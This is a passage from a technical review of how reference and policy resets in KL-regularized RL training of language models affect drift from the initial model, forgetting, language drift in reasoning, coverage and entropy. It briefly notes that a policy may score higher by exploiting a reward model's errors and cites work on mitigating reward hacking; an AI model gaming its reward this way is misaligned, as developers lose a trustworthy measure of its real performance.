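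In that case Elastic Reset would hardly reset anything. Resetting the average to the initial model would not affect the next reset, so the full scheme and the variant without this step would behave alike. Yet the full scheme did better in the ablations, and according to the paper's abstract the policy "recovers quickly after resets", which implies that it first lost some performance. It would also be surprising if undoing 1% of the training raised English BLEU by 6.7 points.

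Part of the answer for film reviews seems to be that the benchmark's 64,000 steps are generated tokens, not weight updates. The code collects 1,280 steps at a time and makes five passes over them in mini-batches of 64, which gives 100 gradient steps per round. The whole run has 50 rounds and 5,000 gradient steps, with about 17 rounds and 1,700 gradient steps between resets. That interval is much shorter than 20,000 steps, but still many times the average's memory if the average moves at every gradient step. The next table shows how much of the initial model would remain in the average at a reset, depending on how often the code updates the average.

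| Average updated after every | Updates between resets | Share left, η = 0.99 | Share left, η = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 1,700 | Below 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Pass over a batch | 85 | 43% | 65% |
| Round of new samples | 17 | 84% | 92% |

The same value of η can therefore mean almost no reset, a partial reset or a nearly complete one. The partial reset best fits the method's name and reported behavior, but this is an inference.

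For translation, the likely place to look is fairseq, the open-source library used for those runs. Its moving-average module mentions a separate setting for how often the average is updated. Zhang and Ba similarly update their anchor only every 10 steps. With η = 0.99 and one update every 100 steps, the average would still contain 13% of the initial model after 20,000 training steps. The library's default decay of 0.9999, applied at every step, would leave nearly the same share.

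Low numerical precision could have a similar effect. A 16-bit average can lose small changes to rounding. It would then stay closer to the initial model than η suggests, and a reset would be stronger than intended. fairseq has an option to keep the average in 32 bits when the model uses 16, but it is off by default.

The actual update frequency of the moving average is uncertain, and it affects which of the explanations above are possible. If the average has a short memory, a reset mainly removes noise from the last few hundred updates, and the policy never returns to an early state while the value function is mature. If the average has a long memory, a reset undoes much of the training, and both explanations remain possible.

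Implementers can avoid the ambiguity by first choosing the share of the initial model to keep in the average, then computing η from it. Keeping half after 1,700 updates requires an η of about 0.9996. Copying η = 0.995 and updating the average at every gradient step would produce almost no reset. *WARP*, which also moves a policy back toward the initial model between rounds, avoids the ambiguity by specifying the share directly.

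### Limits and later use

The experiments are small by current standards. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and none of the three tasks required long reasoning. In the film-review task, 64,000 generated tokens at 48 per completion amount to only about 1,300 reviews. Drift over a run as short as the film-review one may differ in kind from drift over thousands of large batches, where the policy has time to acquire abilities that a return toward the initial model could erase.

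The task scores also come from the reward that training optimized, or something close to it. The sentiment classifier and the StackLLaMA reward model served as training rewards, and German BLEU closely follows what the translation models learned to improve. A higher score from the same reward model could mean that the answers are better or that the policy exploits the model's errors more successfully, and comparing reward at equal drift doesn't show which. The drift results don't have this weakness, but a separate gold reward or human judges would give a better test of task performance.

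Another weakness is that Noukhovitch and colleagues picked the reset time by hand. A reset shortly before the end of a run leaves no time to recover, while an early one has little drift to remove. Nikishin and colleagues, who also had to choose when to reset, suggested that a future version could use signals from the training run. For Elastic Reset, a limit on measured drift would be a natural trigger, but someone would first have to decide which abilities to measure. Nikishin and colleagues also suggested reducing the drop after a reset by sampling for a while from a mixture of the old and new agents. Elastic Reset does something similar by placing the policy between its trained and initial weights.

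As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of Elastic Reset and no later training recipe that uses it. Noukhovitch has since co-authored *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which mentions Elastic Reset as related work but uses reference resets in its experiments. In iterated RLHF, developers sometimes use a cruder form of the idea by restarting from the initial model after retraining the reward model.

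One likely reason for the lack of follow-up is the shift from PPO to GRPO, which has no value function to carry across a reset. GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, adjusts to the reset policy immediately. This avoids the outdated predictions described earlier, but the baseline also retains nothing learned before the reset. Elastic Reset should therefore lose most of its advantage under GRPO if it worked mainly because of its mature value function, but should carry over if the benefit came from averaging. Comparing the two on a small reasoning model would take little compute, but the run would also need to measure abilities outside the reward, since reduced drift may not show up in the reward itself.

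## How far the policy ends up from the initial model

A reference reset removes the penalty for the distance the policy has already moved, so the policy's total distance from the initial model can grow with every reset. How much it grows depends on whether training converges between resets.

### When every stage converges

Call the training between two resets a stage, and suppose that each stage reaches its optimum. By the formula for the best penalized policy, each stage multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. After K stages the policy is

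π_K(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y)/β) / Z_K(x),

where Z_K(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A single stage with the initial model as a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/K has exactly the same optimum. Resetting the reference therefore weakens the penalty toward the initial model a little more each time, even though β never changes.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this equivalence and tests it on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. It compares a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06 to a run with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, which should match after about five stages. At step 1,200 their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets, which the equivalence can't explain. The team searched for good coefficients between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed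 reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets, which also fits the formula.

The formula extends to runs whose settings change between stages. If β changes, the values of 1/β add up. If the reward changes, each stage contributes its own factor exp(r/β) to the final policy. A flawed reward from an early stage can therefore still affect the policy after developers correct the reward. With a fixed reference, further training would eventually remove this effect, because the optimum depends only on the current reward.

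The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the initial model gives a good answer 10% of the time. With β = 1, each stage multiplies the odds of a good answer by e, about 2.72.

| Stage | Good answers | Local divergence | Sum of local divergences | Cumulative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
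| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 0.42 | 1.96 |

Five stages end at the same policy as one stage with β = 0.2. The divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.12 nats in any stage, and the five stages' divergences sum to 0.42 nats, but the final policy is 1.96 nats from the initial model.

More stages would bring the policy closer to 100% good answers, and cumulative divergence would approach ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It can't go higher here because the formula never changes the proportions among the good answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the initial model restricted to correct answers has the smallest divergence of all policies that are always correct. So with exact optimization and a right-or-wrong reward, resets cause no needless drift. Real training also changes things the reward ignores, and those changes can accumulate across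 resets.

### Why KL divergences do not add up

For any single response, the changes from successive stages do add up:

log(π_K/π0) = log(π_1/π0) + log(π_2/π_1) + … + log(π_K/π_(K−1)).

A KL divergence is an average of such log ratios. A stage's local divergence averages over answers from that stage's policy, while the cumulative divergence averages over answers from the final policy. In the example, stage 1 gives a good answer a log ratio of 0.84 and any other answer −0.16. The stage 1 policy gives a good answer only 23% of the time, so the local divergence is 0.07 nats. The final policy gives a good answer 94% of the time, so the same change contributes 0.78 nats to the cumulative divergence.

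The gap can widen quickly, as in the example of a bell curve with a variance of 1. Moving its mean by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/2 nats. If a training run moves the mean by 0.5 in the same direction ten times, each move has a local divergence of 0.125 nats, and these sum to 1.25 nats. But the mean has moved by 5 in total, so the cumulative divergence is 12.5 nats. Doubling the number of moves would quadruple the cumulative divergence.

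Cumulative divergence depends on the direction of the moves as well as their size. If the ten moves were all perpendicular to each other, it would be only 1.25 nats. If the last five reversed the first five, it would be zero. In both cases, a log of local divergence would look the same as if all ten moves went in the same direction.

If the policy keeps moving in a constant direction, adding the square roots of the local divergences and squaring the sum gives a rough estimate of its total divergence from the initial model. This rule of thumb comes from the bell-curve case, where the square roots add up. For the five local values in the table, it gives 2.02 nats, close to the true 1.96. A team that recorded only the local divergence just before each reset could use this calculation as a warning of how far the policy may have moved.

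### When stages end before converging

The β/K result is of little use for runs with a very small coefficient, such as the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, because in practice no stage of such a run comes close to converging. The policy's distance from the initial model then depends on how fast the policy moves, and a simplified model gives an estimate of that distance.

The model is the one Zhang and Ba use to analyze the EMA anchor, applied to a single direction in weight space with a constant reward gradient g. Let a stand for αβλ, the product of the learning rate, the penalty coefficient and the policy's sensitivity in that direction. Without a penalty, the policy would move by αg at every step, its free speed. With one, its distance from the reference follows

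new distance = (1 − a) · old distance + αg.

Under a fixed reference, the policy slows down and stops at a distance of αg/a from the reference. Without the pull toward the reference, it would cover that distance in 1/a steps, or 100 steps when a = 0.01.

With a reset every n steps, the policy regains its free speed after each reset and then slows down again. Its average speed, as a share of the free speed, is

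(1 − (1 − a)^n) / (n · a).

For an EMA anchor that updates at every step, the earlier analysis gives a constant share of (1 − η)/(1 − η + a). The table compares the distance the policy covers with the distance it would cover at free speed. The first results column is for a 2,000-step run. The others apply to runs of any length, except for a short initial phase with the EMA anchor.

| a | Fixed reference, 2,000 steps | Reset every 500 steps | Reset every 100 steps | EMA anchor, η = 0.99 |
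|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 43% | 79% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 98% | 99.5% | 99% |

Moving the reference matters most in directions where a is large, meaning small weight changes alter the text a lot. In flat directions, the penalty hardly slows the policy, whichever reference is used. At Zhang and Ba's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, a reaches 0.01 only where λ is about ten million. They also update their anchor only every 10 steps, which lowers the EMA figure for a = 0.01 from 50% to about 9%.

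A log of local divergence can be misleading. In this model, with a = 0.01, shortening the interval between resets from 500 steps to 100 lowers the highest local divergence in the log by about 60%, because the policy has less time to move away from each reference. But the policy moves away from the initial model about three times as fast. Since divergence grows with the square of distance, the cumulative divergence after a long run is about ten times as large.

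Resets also preserve random movement. Suppose the reward doesn't depend on some direction in weight space, such as one that affects an aspect of writing style, and the updates only move the weights randomly along it. A fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back, so its average squared distance from the initial model levels off. A reset makes the policy's current position the new reference, so the penalty no longer undoes the movement up to that point. With a = 0.01 and a reset every 500 steps, the average squared distance after 10,000 steps is 20 times what it would be with a fixed reference, but only a tenth of what it would be without any penalty.

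The percentages only illustrate how the interval, the coefficient and the distance depend on one another, because real runs use Adam and their reward gradient shrinks as the policy improves.

### How policy resets reduce the distance

Policy resets directly reduce cumulative divergence, and by a larger proportion than they reduce the change in weights. Under the same quadratic approximation, moving the policy's weights halfway back to the initial model removes three quarters of the divergence. *WARP* usually keeps 30% of the change in weights between rounds, which would leave 9% of the divergence. The approximation is less reliable when the policy has moved far from the initial model.

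For StackLLaMA, Noukhovitch and colleagues recorded the KL divergence from the pretrained model throughout training, because calculating perplexity at every epoch would have taken too much computation. PPO and Elastic Reset both used a penalty coefficient of 0.02, and their curves stayed together until the first reset, at epoch 260 of 600. Elastic Reset's divergence dropped only slightly at that point. It dropped much more sharply at the second reset, at epoch 520, while the reward stayed about the same.

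Elastic Reset finished with a lower divergence than PPO, but the measurement came only 80 epochs after a reset, which favors Elastic Reset. The benefit was smaller for perplexity on Stack Exchange text, which rose from 4.43 in the initial model to 4.62 with PPO and 4.57 with Elastic Reset. The resets therefore prevented about a quarter of the increase. At low rewards, Elastic Reset had the same divergence as PPO or slightly more, and it had an advantage only at higher rewards.

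### What NVIDIA's logs measure

*Scaling Up RL* plots a curve labeled only "KL divergence" across its eight runs. The KL term in the training objective uses the current reference, and the section on resets describes spikes in the divergence "against the reference policy". The curve therefore almost certainly shows divergence from the current reference, so a fall after a hard reset doesn't mean the policy moved closer to the initial model.

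The NVIDIA team doesn't report the divergence between its final model and the initial one. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this measurement for any long reasoning run with reference resets. The closest is the summarization experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which plots the gold reward against KL from the initial model, but its runs lasted about 1,500 steps and used a learned reward. The divergence would be easy to measure for NVIDIA's model because the initial and final weights are both public.

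### Does divergence predict forgetting?

A large cumulative divergence isn't necessarily harmful, since a policy has to change to improve, but the model may lose other abilities along the way. *RL's Razor* offers the best-known evidence linking divergence to this loss. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO preserved the old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

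The best predictor of forgetting was divergence from the initial model on the new task's prompts. In the language-model results, a quadratic fit on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship more closely in a small network, which they first trained to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how well different measures of change predicted that forgetting.

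| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0 ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π0) | 0.93 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, weighted by sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

The best measure, KL(π0 ‖ π), reverses the arguments of the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π0). The team constructed training labels with the smallest possible divergence from the initial model. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL did, which suggests that RL reduces forgetting by staying close to the initial model rather than through the algorithm itself. According to the paper, RL stays close because it learns from the policy's own samples, and so reweights answers the model already gives.

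Other results link divergence to forgetting less consistently. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL(π0 ‖ π) and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared several ways of teaching a model new facts. Higher divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another it often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each of these correlations rests on six data points, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

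*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant challenge for resets. The researchers trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may already know older ones from pretraining, which would make forgetting look milder than it is. RL caused severe forgetting of the earlier tasks. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the policy saved after the previous task did not prevent this forgetting, and the penalty slowed learning on the new task.

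Luo and colleagues' setup amounts to resetting the reference at each change of task. They argue that the penalty fails to prevent forgetting because it measures divergence on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the policy changes on earlier tasks. The two are correlated only when the tasks are similar. This result is consistent with *RL's Razor* if old, well-practiced abilities survive small changes better than newly learned skills, though neither paper tests that explanation.

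Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on forgetting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task can fall by at most

√(D/2),

where D is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, summed over a whole response and averaged over the old task's prompts. At D = 0.02 nats the loss is at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the formula allows a loss of 100 points and so guarantees nothing. For answers of 8,000 tokens, an average divergence of just 0.00025 nats per token is enough to reach that level. The losses allowed in successive stages also add up, so ten stages of 0.02 nats each could in principle destroy the ability completely.

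### The proof that language can drift without limit

Some of the drift may affect the language in which a model reasons. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the average of KL(P ‖ π) over prompts, where π is the policy and P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that humans would write. They prove that rewards for correct final answers place no limit on this drift. The proof requires only that P exists, though nobody can compute it.

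The analysis assumes that the vocabulary and text lengths are finite, and that P, the models and the training data all give every possible text a nonzero probability. The reward is 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. A training run can be any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls.

Under these assumptions, the first theorem states that language drift has no upper bound. The reward depends only on the answer, so human-like reasoning can become arbitrarily rare without reducing the reward, provided the model's answers stay as accurate. A second theorem shows that drift does have an upper bound under supervised fine-tuning, because the model has to keep giving reasonable probability to a fixed set of written examples.

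The definition of a training run covers any path through the space of models along which reward doesn't fall, whether or not an actual optimizer would follow it. The theorem therefore shows that a model can drift without limit without lowering the reward, but not that RL produces such drift. Sullivan and Koller make the same distinction and note that, according to *RL's Razor*, RL tends toward solutions close to the initial model.

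The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum of a single penalized stage can't reduce any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Language drift, as Sullivan and Koller define it, can therefore increase by at most 1/β nats. After K converged stages with reference resets, the limit is K/β, which grows without bound as resets are added. At the coefficients in current reasoning recipes, the limit is very loose even without resets, since β = 0.001 allows an increase of 1,000 nats per response in one stage.

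By the third theorem, any cap on language drift also limits the reward, because a higher cap always allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing some performance. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the loss, which may be tiny. Suppose human reasoning leads to the right answer half the time. A policy can reach 99% accuracy with a drift of only 1.6 nats, and 99.9% with 2.8 nats, by producing the same human-like correct solutions more often. Only perfect accuracy requires infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems humans rarely solve, right answers would have to follow reasoning that humans would not write, or reasoning whose words had changed their meaning.

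Experiments by Sullivan and Koller provide some evidence that drift occurs in practice. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school-level math problems, using both RL and supervised fine-tuning with five random seeds each. Other language models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, solutions were harder to follow after RL than after supervised fine-tuning, even among versions with similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference.

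The suggested explanation is that drift appears when a model has to discover new behavior. The Qwen base model already gave a right answer in about 61% of cases but often kept writing afterward, so RL mostly had to teach it to stop. Llama and Gemma started below 10%. Again except for Qwen, models trained from different seeds also had more trouble reading each other's solutions after RL, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. None of the runs used reference resets.

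### Keeping the total under control

The remedy that takes the least compute is to log the divergence from the initial model separately from the training penalty. KL(π0 ‖ π) is particularly convenient because it needs samples only from the initial model. Before training, a team can generate a few hundred responses from that model and store them with the probabilities it assigned. Each later check requires only running the current policy over the stored texts, so the initial model doesn't need to stay in memory. NVIDIA's training batches contained about 4,000 answers, so these checks would add little compute.

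The usual direction, KL(π ‖ π0), is also worth logging because it increases more when the policy starts writing text that was almost impossible under the initial model. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest including prompts from outside the training task that cover the abilities the team wants to keep.

Logging only reveals the drift. To restrain it, developers can keep the resettable reference and add a second penalty toward the initial model, with its own coefficient β0. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that reference resets alone give no direct control over how closely the policy follows the initial model, and a second penalty would supply it. If every stage converges, the best policy in each stage is

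π(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x)^w · π0(y|x)^(1−w) · exp(r(x, y)/(β + β0)), with w = β/(β + β0).

The policy approaches the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient β0, however often the resettable reference is updated. In the 10% example with β = 1 and β0 = 0.2, the policy gives good answers 69% of the time after five stages and 88% after ten, and it never exceeds 94%. The resettable reference affects only how quickly the policy approaches that optimum, while β0 determines how far it ends up from the initial model. This restores the limit that resets were meant to remove, but at a level the developers have chosen. Keeping the fixed reference also requires running another model on every training sample.

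*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives theoretical support for a penalty toward the initial model. It shows that KL-regularized RL can avoid losing an old behavior entirely when its target distribution explicitly includes that behavior. A penalty toward the initial model keeps the old behavior in the target. After a reference reset, a behavior that had nearly vanished gets little protection, because the new reference preserves only what the policy still did at the time of the reset.

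The last option is a hard cap on cumulative divergence. When the policy reaches the cap, the team can stop training, raise β0 or move the policy partway back toward the initial model. In the 10% example, a cap of 1 nat would limit good answers to about 69%. Theory offers little help in choosing a cap for a real model. The bound from Luo and colleagues guarantees a loss of less than 10 points only below 0.02 nats per response, which is probably far too strict for a model learning to reason at length. To find a usable cap, the team would have to test checkpoints on the abilities it wants to preserve and note the divergence at which those abilities start to decline.

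## Whether resets renew exploration

Researchers often justify resets as a way to let the policy explore again. Exploration can mean variety in the samples, a reasonable chance of producing good but rare answers, or room for the policy to keep changing, and resets affect each of these differently.

### Variety, coverage and room to move

Entropy measures variety, not correctness. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, low entropy means only that a model assigns high probability to its own text. Coverage measures how easily the policy finds good answers. A policy can have low entropy and excellent coverage if it gives the right answer 99% of the time, or high entropy and no coverage if it spreads its probability over a hundred wrong answers. How much further the policy can change depends on the training objective, mainly on the strength of the KL penalty.

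A reference reset leaves the policy unchanged and only lets it move further from the initial model. The reset also removes a penalty that could have helped restore lost variety. Suppose a prompt has two equally correct solutions, A and B, which the initial model writes equally often, and training happens to favor A until the policy writes it 99% of the time. A KL penalty toward the initial model would favor writing B more often, but after a reset the reference also writes A 99% of the time, so the penalty no longer does this.

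| State | A | B | Entropy | Best split under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 99% | 1% | 0.06 nats | 50–50 |
| After a reference reset | 99% | 1% | 0.06 nats | 99–1 |
| After a policy reset halfway back | 91% | 9% | 0.31 nats | 50–50 |
| After a full policy reset | 50% | 50% | 0.69 nats | 50–50 |

The last column follows from the formula for the optimal penalized policy, which multiplies the reference probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor and so preserves their proportions. With the initial model as reference, even a weak penalty makes an even split optimal, although the policy may take very long to reach it. After a reference reset, the accidental 99–1 split becomes optimal instead.

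A policy reset undoes useful learning, but it immediately restores variety and can also restore coverage. If training has lowered the probability of a good answer from 10% to 0.01%, resetting halfway raises it to about 0.33%, which cuts the average number of samples needed to find that answer from 10,000 to about 300. (The halfway row assumes that each solution has its own adjustable score and that the reset halves the change in each.)

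### How coverage can collapse while reward rises

Huang and colleagues developed the main theory connecting reference resets to exploration. They define the coverage of a policy π as

C(π) = E_x[1 / π(Y*_x | x)],

where Y*_x is the set of responses with the highest possible reward on prompt x. For one prompt, this is the expected number of samples needed to find a best response, so a smaller C means better coverage. Because C averages these numbers over prompts, a few very hard prompts can dominate it. If the initial model finds a best response once in a million tries on just 1% of prompts, C is at least 10,000.

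If we draw N samples from the initial model and keep the best one, the probability of missing a best response is at most C/N, where C depends on the initial model's coverage, meaning how likely it is to produce a best response. Huang and colleagues ask which RL algorithms can also learn from a number of samples that depends on this initial coverage. This is harder for RL than for repeated sampling because RL samples from a policy that changes during training, and its coverage may get worse.

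They show that it can get exponentially worse. In their example, a single prompt has one best response with reward 1, a near miss with reward 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε responses with reward 0, where ε is the shortfall in average reward that the developer will accept. The initial model produces the best response with probability 1/6, the near miss with probability 1/3, and a zero-reward response otherwise. Each response has its own adjustable score, and training uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise or interference between responses.

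Policy-gradient training changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. With ε = 0.01, the near miss has a reward of 0.97 and the average reward is 0.49. The first update raises the best response's score by 1/6 × 0.51, or 0.085, and the near miss's by 1/3 × 0.48, or 0.16. The near miss gains faster only because it started out more common, and the ratio between the two updates grows with its lead. If the near miss reaches 98% and the best response falls to 1%, the near miss's score still rises more than 20 times as fast. Average reward keeps rising throughout this phase because the near miss replaces worthless responses.

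The theorem states that a policy that becomes and stays accurate to within ε must first reach a C on the order of exp(1/(4√ε)), and then needs a similarly large number of steps to recover. The exponential matters only when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, the stated lower bound on C is below the starting value of 6, so the theorem does not guarantee a collapse. At ε = 0.001, the best response must become rarer than about 1 in 390, and at ε = 0.0001, rarer than 1 in ten billion.

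The collapse also loses little reward, since the near miss scores only 3ε less than the best response. The collapse matters when a near miss is useless, such as a program that passes all but one of its tests. NVIDIA's programming reward, the fraction of tests passed, could lead to this kind of collapse. With a right-or-wrong reward and a single prompt, coverage can't worsen while average reward rises, because average reward is the probability of a best response. With many prompts, coverage can worsen on some of them while the average reward over all of them rises.

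### Why a weak penalty does not prevent it

In this example, the final policy stays within ε of the maximum only if β is at most about 2.2ε, or 0.022 for ε = 0.01. A larger β would hold the policy too close to the initial model, which gives the near miss a higher probability than the best response.

A penalty this weak acts too late to recover a response that has become rare. Suppose the best response's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its value under the initial model. The penalty then gives the response a bonus of β ln 1,000, or about 0.15, but the update also scales with that probability. As the probability falls, the bonus grows only logarithmically, so it can't make up for the shrinking updates.

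### Mirror descent

Ordinary gradient methods take a step that improves the objective without moving the weights too far. Mirror descent does the same with a different measure of distance, which here is KL divergence. Each step maximizes expected reward minus β times the new policy's divergence from the current policy. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

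Each exact step multiplies a response's probability by the same factor whether the response is common or rare, unlike a policy-gradient update. In the example with ε = 0.01 and β = 1, each step raises the best response's probability relative to the near miss's by a factor of exp(0.03), or about 3%. The best response starts half as likely as the near miss and becomes equally likely after about 23 steps. After t exact steps, the shortfall in average reward is at most β ln C(π0)/t.

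A language model can't take an exact step, so Huang and colleagues analyze an approximate version, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD):

1. Copy the current policy into the reference.
2. Train with a strong KL penalty toward this reference, until the policy is close to the exact solution for this stage.
3. Repeat for T stages.

During a stage, the penalty stops the probability of a common response from rising once it has gained its share. The probabilities of rarer good responses rise more slowly but continue until they have gained theirs. The next reset lets all of them rise again. A strong penalty therefore protects coverage, and the resets keep it from limiting the final result.

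### How accurately each stage must be solved

The central theorem assumes that the policy at the end of every stage satisfies

KL(π_next ‖ π_exact) ≤ 1 / (64 · C(π0) · T² · (1 + ln T)),

where π_exact is the exact solution for that stage. Under this condition, the final shortfall in reward is at most β ln(2C(π0))/T. On most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the initial model did.

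The condition is very strict. With C(π0) = 10 and 25 stages, about the number in *DeepSeek-R1*, the allowed error is 6 × 10⁻⁷ nats for a whole response. For an 8,000-token response, that is less than 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token, and numerical rounding alone would probably cause a larger error. With these numbers, the theorem guarantees that coverage is protected on at least 76% of prompts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so resets may still help when training violates it, though the theorem then guarantees nothing.

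### PPO and GRPO with and without clipping

Huang and colleagues apply the theory to simplified versions of PPO and GRPO that use raw rewards instead of advantages. The version without clipping, PPO-NoClip, samples a batch from the current policy at the start of each stage and takes many gradient steps on that batch. It weights each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one to correct for sampling from an older policy. The updated policy then becomes the next reference and the source of the next batch.

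For this version they prove that the number of samples and gradient steps grows no faster than roughly C(π0)/ε³, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. The proof covers models with fixed internal features, where training adjusts only the final weights and the reward is a linear function of the same features. It sets β to at least the size of the largest reward.

As ε shrinks, an exponential bound eventually exceeds one that grows as 1/ε³. If we ignore the omitted factors, however, the upper bound for PPO-NoClip falls below the lower bound for fixed-reference training only once ε is around 0.0001. The theory therefore doesn't show that resets save steps at ordinary levels of accuracy.

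The version with clipping, PPO-Lite, also covers more complex models, provided they can represent each stage's exact solution. Clipping limits how much a few responses with extreme ratios can distort the estimate, so fewer samples are needed. The guarantee assumes that an optimizer solves each stage accurately, and doesn't bound how many gradient steps this takes.

In this analysis, the penalty determines each stage's target and the clipping range has to be wide enough to include it, so clipping does not replace the penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 1, the range for the ratio of a whole response is 0.14 to 7.4. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question.

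The theory also covers a method that has no separate penalty term. To train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, the Kimi team fitted β log(π/π_t) to each response's reward minus a baseline, where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. With a suitable baseline, these two quantities are equal for the exact mirror-descent solution. The team updates π_t every round, so reference resets are built into the method.

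### An experiment with 102 responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small simulation that has one best response with reward 1, a near miss with reward 0.8 and 100 responses with reward 0. The initial policy gives the best response a probability of 1/16 and the near miss 1/3. They made the reward gap larger and the best response rarer than in the theorem so that the collapse would be easier to see. All runs use exact gradients and the same learning rate.

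| Reference | β | Steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

With the fixed reference, coverage collapsed and reward plateaued for a long time before rising again. Coverage kept improving when the reference was reset every 100 steps. The penalty of 0.042 is close to the strongest that still allows the target reward, so a needlessly weak penalty did not put the fixed reference at a disadvantage.

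The simulation doesn't compare resets with the equivalent schedule, a fixed reference with a gradually weakening penalty. It therefore shows the benefit of a strong penalty that allows continued progress, but not whether the reference has to move. The summarization experiment described earlier made this comparison in RLHF, and resets performed better.

### Which assumptions real training meets

Reasoning runs with reference resets have the same outline as APMD but very different settings.

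| | Theory | Reasoning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | β at least the size of the largest reward | β = 0.0001 or 0.001, with rewards up to 1 |
| End of a stage | Policy close to the exact solution | A fixed number of steps, or a warning sign |
| Model | Fixed features in the PPO-NoClip proof | All weights train |
| Response | A single unit | Thousands of tokens, each with its own ratio and penalty |

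The size of the penalty is the most important difference. In the theory, resets protect coverage because the penalty becomes strong enough to hold back common solutions while rarer ones catch up. With a β this small, the penalty never becomes that strong, and no stage comes close to its exact solution. Huang and colleagues note that developers often take only one to four gradient steps per batch, and that many either omit the penalty or treat it as if the reference were fixed.

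The initial model must also have reasonable coverage, which is doubtful for a broad set of hard problems. An extension of the theorem relaxes this requirement by comparing the final policy with any chosen target policy instead of a perfect one, so the guarantee depends on how well the initial model covers that target.

The theory thus supports combining a strong penalty with regular resets, which few teams do. It gives little support to the claim that resets preserved coverage in *DeepSeek-R1* or in NVIDIA's runs. It does suggest that those teams try raising β by a factor of a hundred or more while keeping the resets.

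### Evidence on entropy

*Scaling Up RL* compares four ways of handling entropy. Plain GRPO with no KL penalty lost most of its entropy early in training and did not recover it. Three additions each reduced the problem to some extent:

- a KL penalty with β = 0.0001;
- a higher upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens gain more probability from one batch;
- an adaptive bonus for entropy, which switches on and off to hold entropy near a chosen target.

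The adaptive bonus offered the most control, but the NVIDIA team found that its target needed careful tuning. They chose the penalty and the higher clipping limit for the main runs. They also sampled at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities during generation, but found that this only delayed the loss of entropy.

None of the four settings included a reference reset. If the penalty preserved entropy by pulling the policy toward the more varied initial model, a reset would remove part of the benefit seen in this comparison. After a late reset, the penalty would instead preserve the lower entropy of the new reference.

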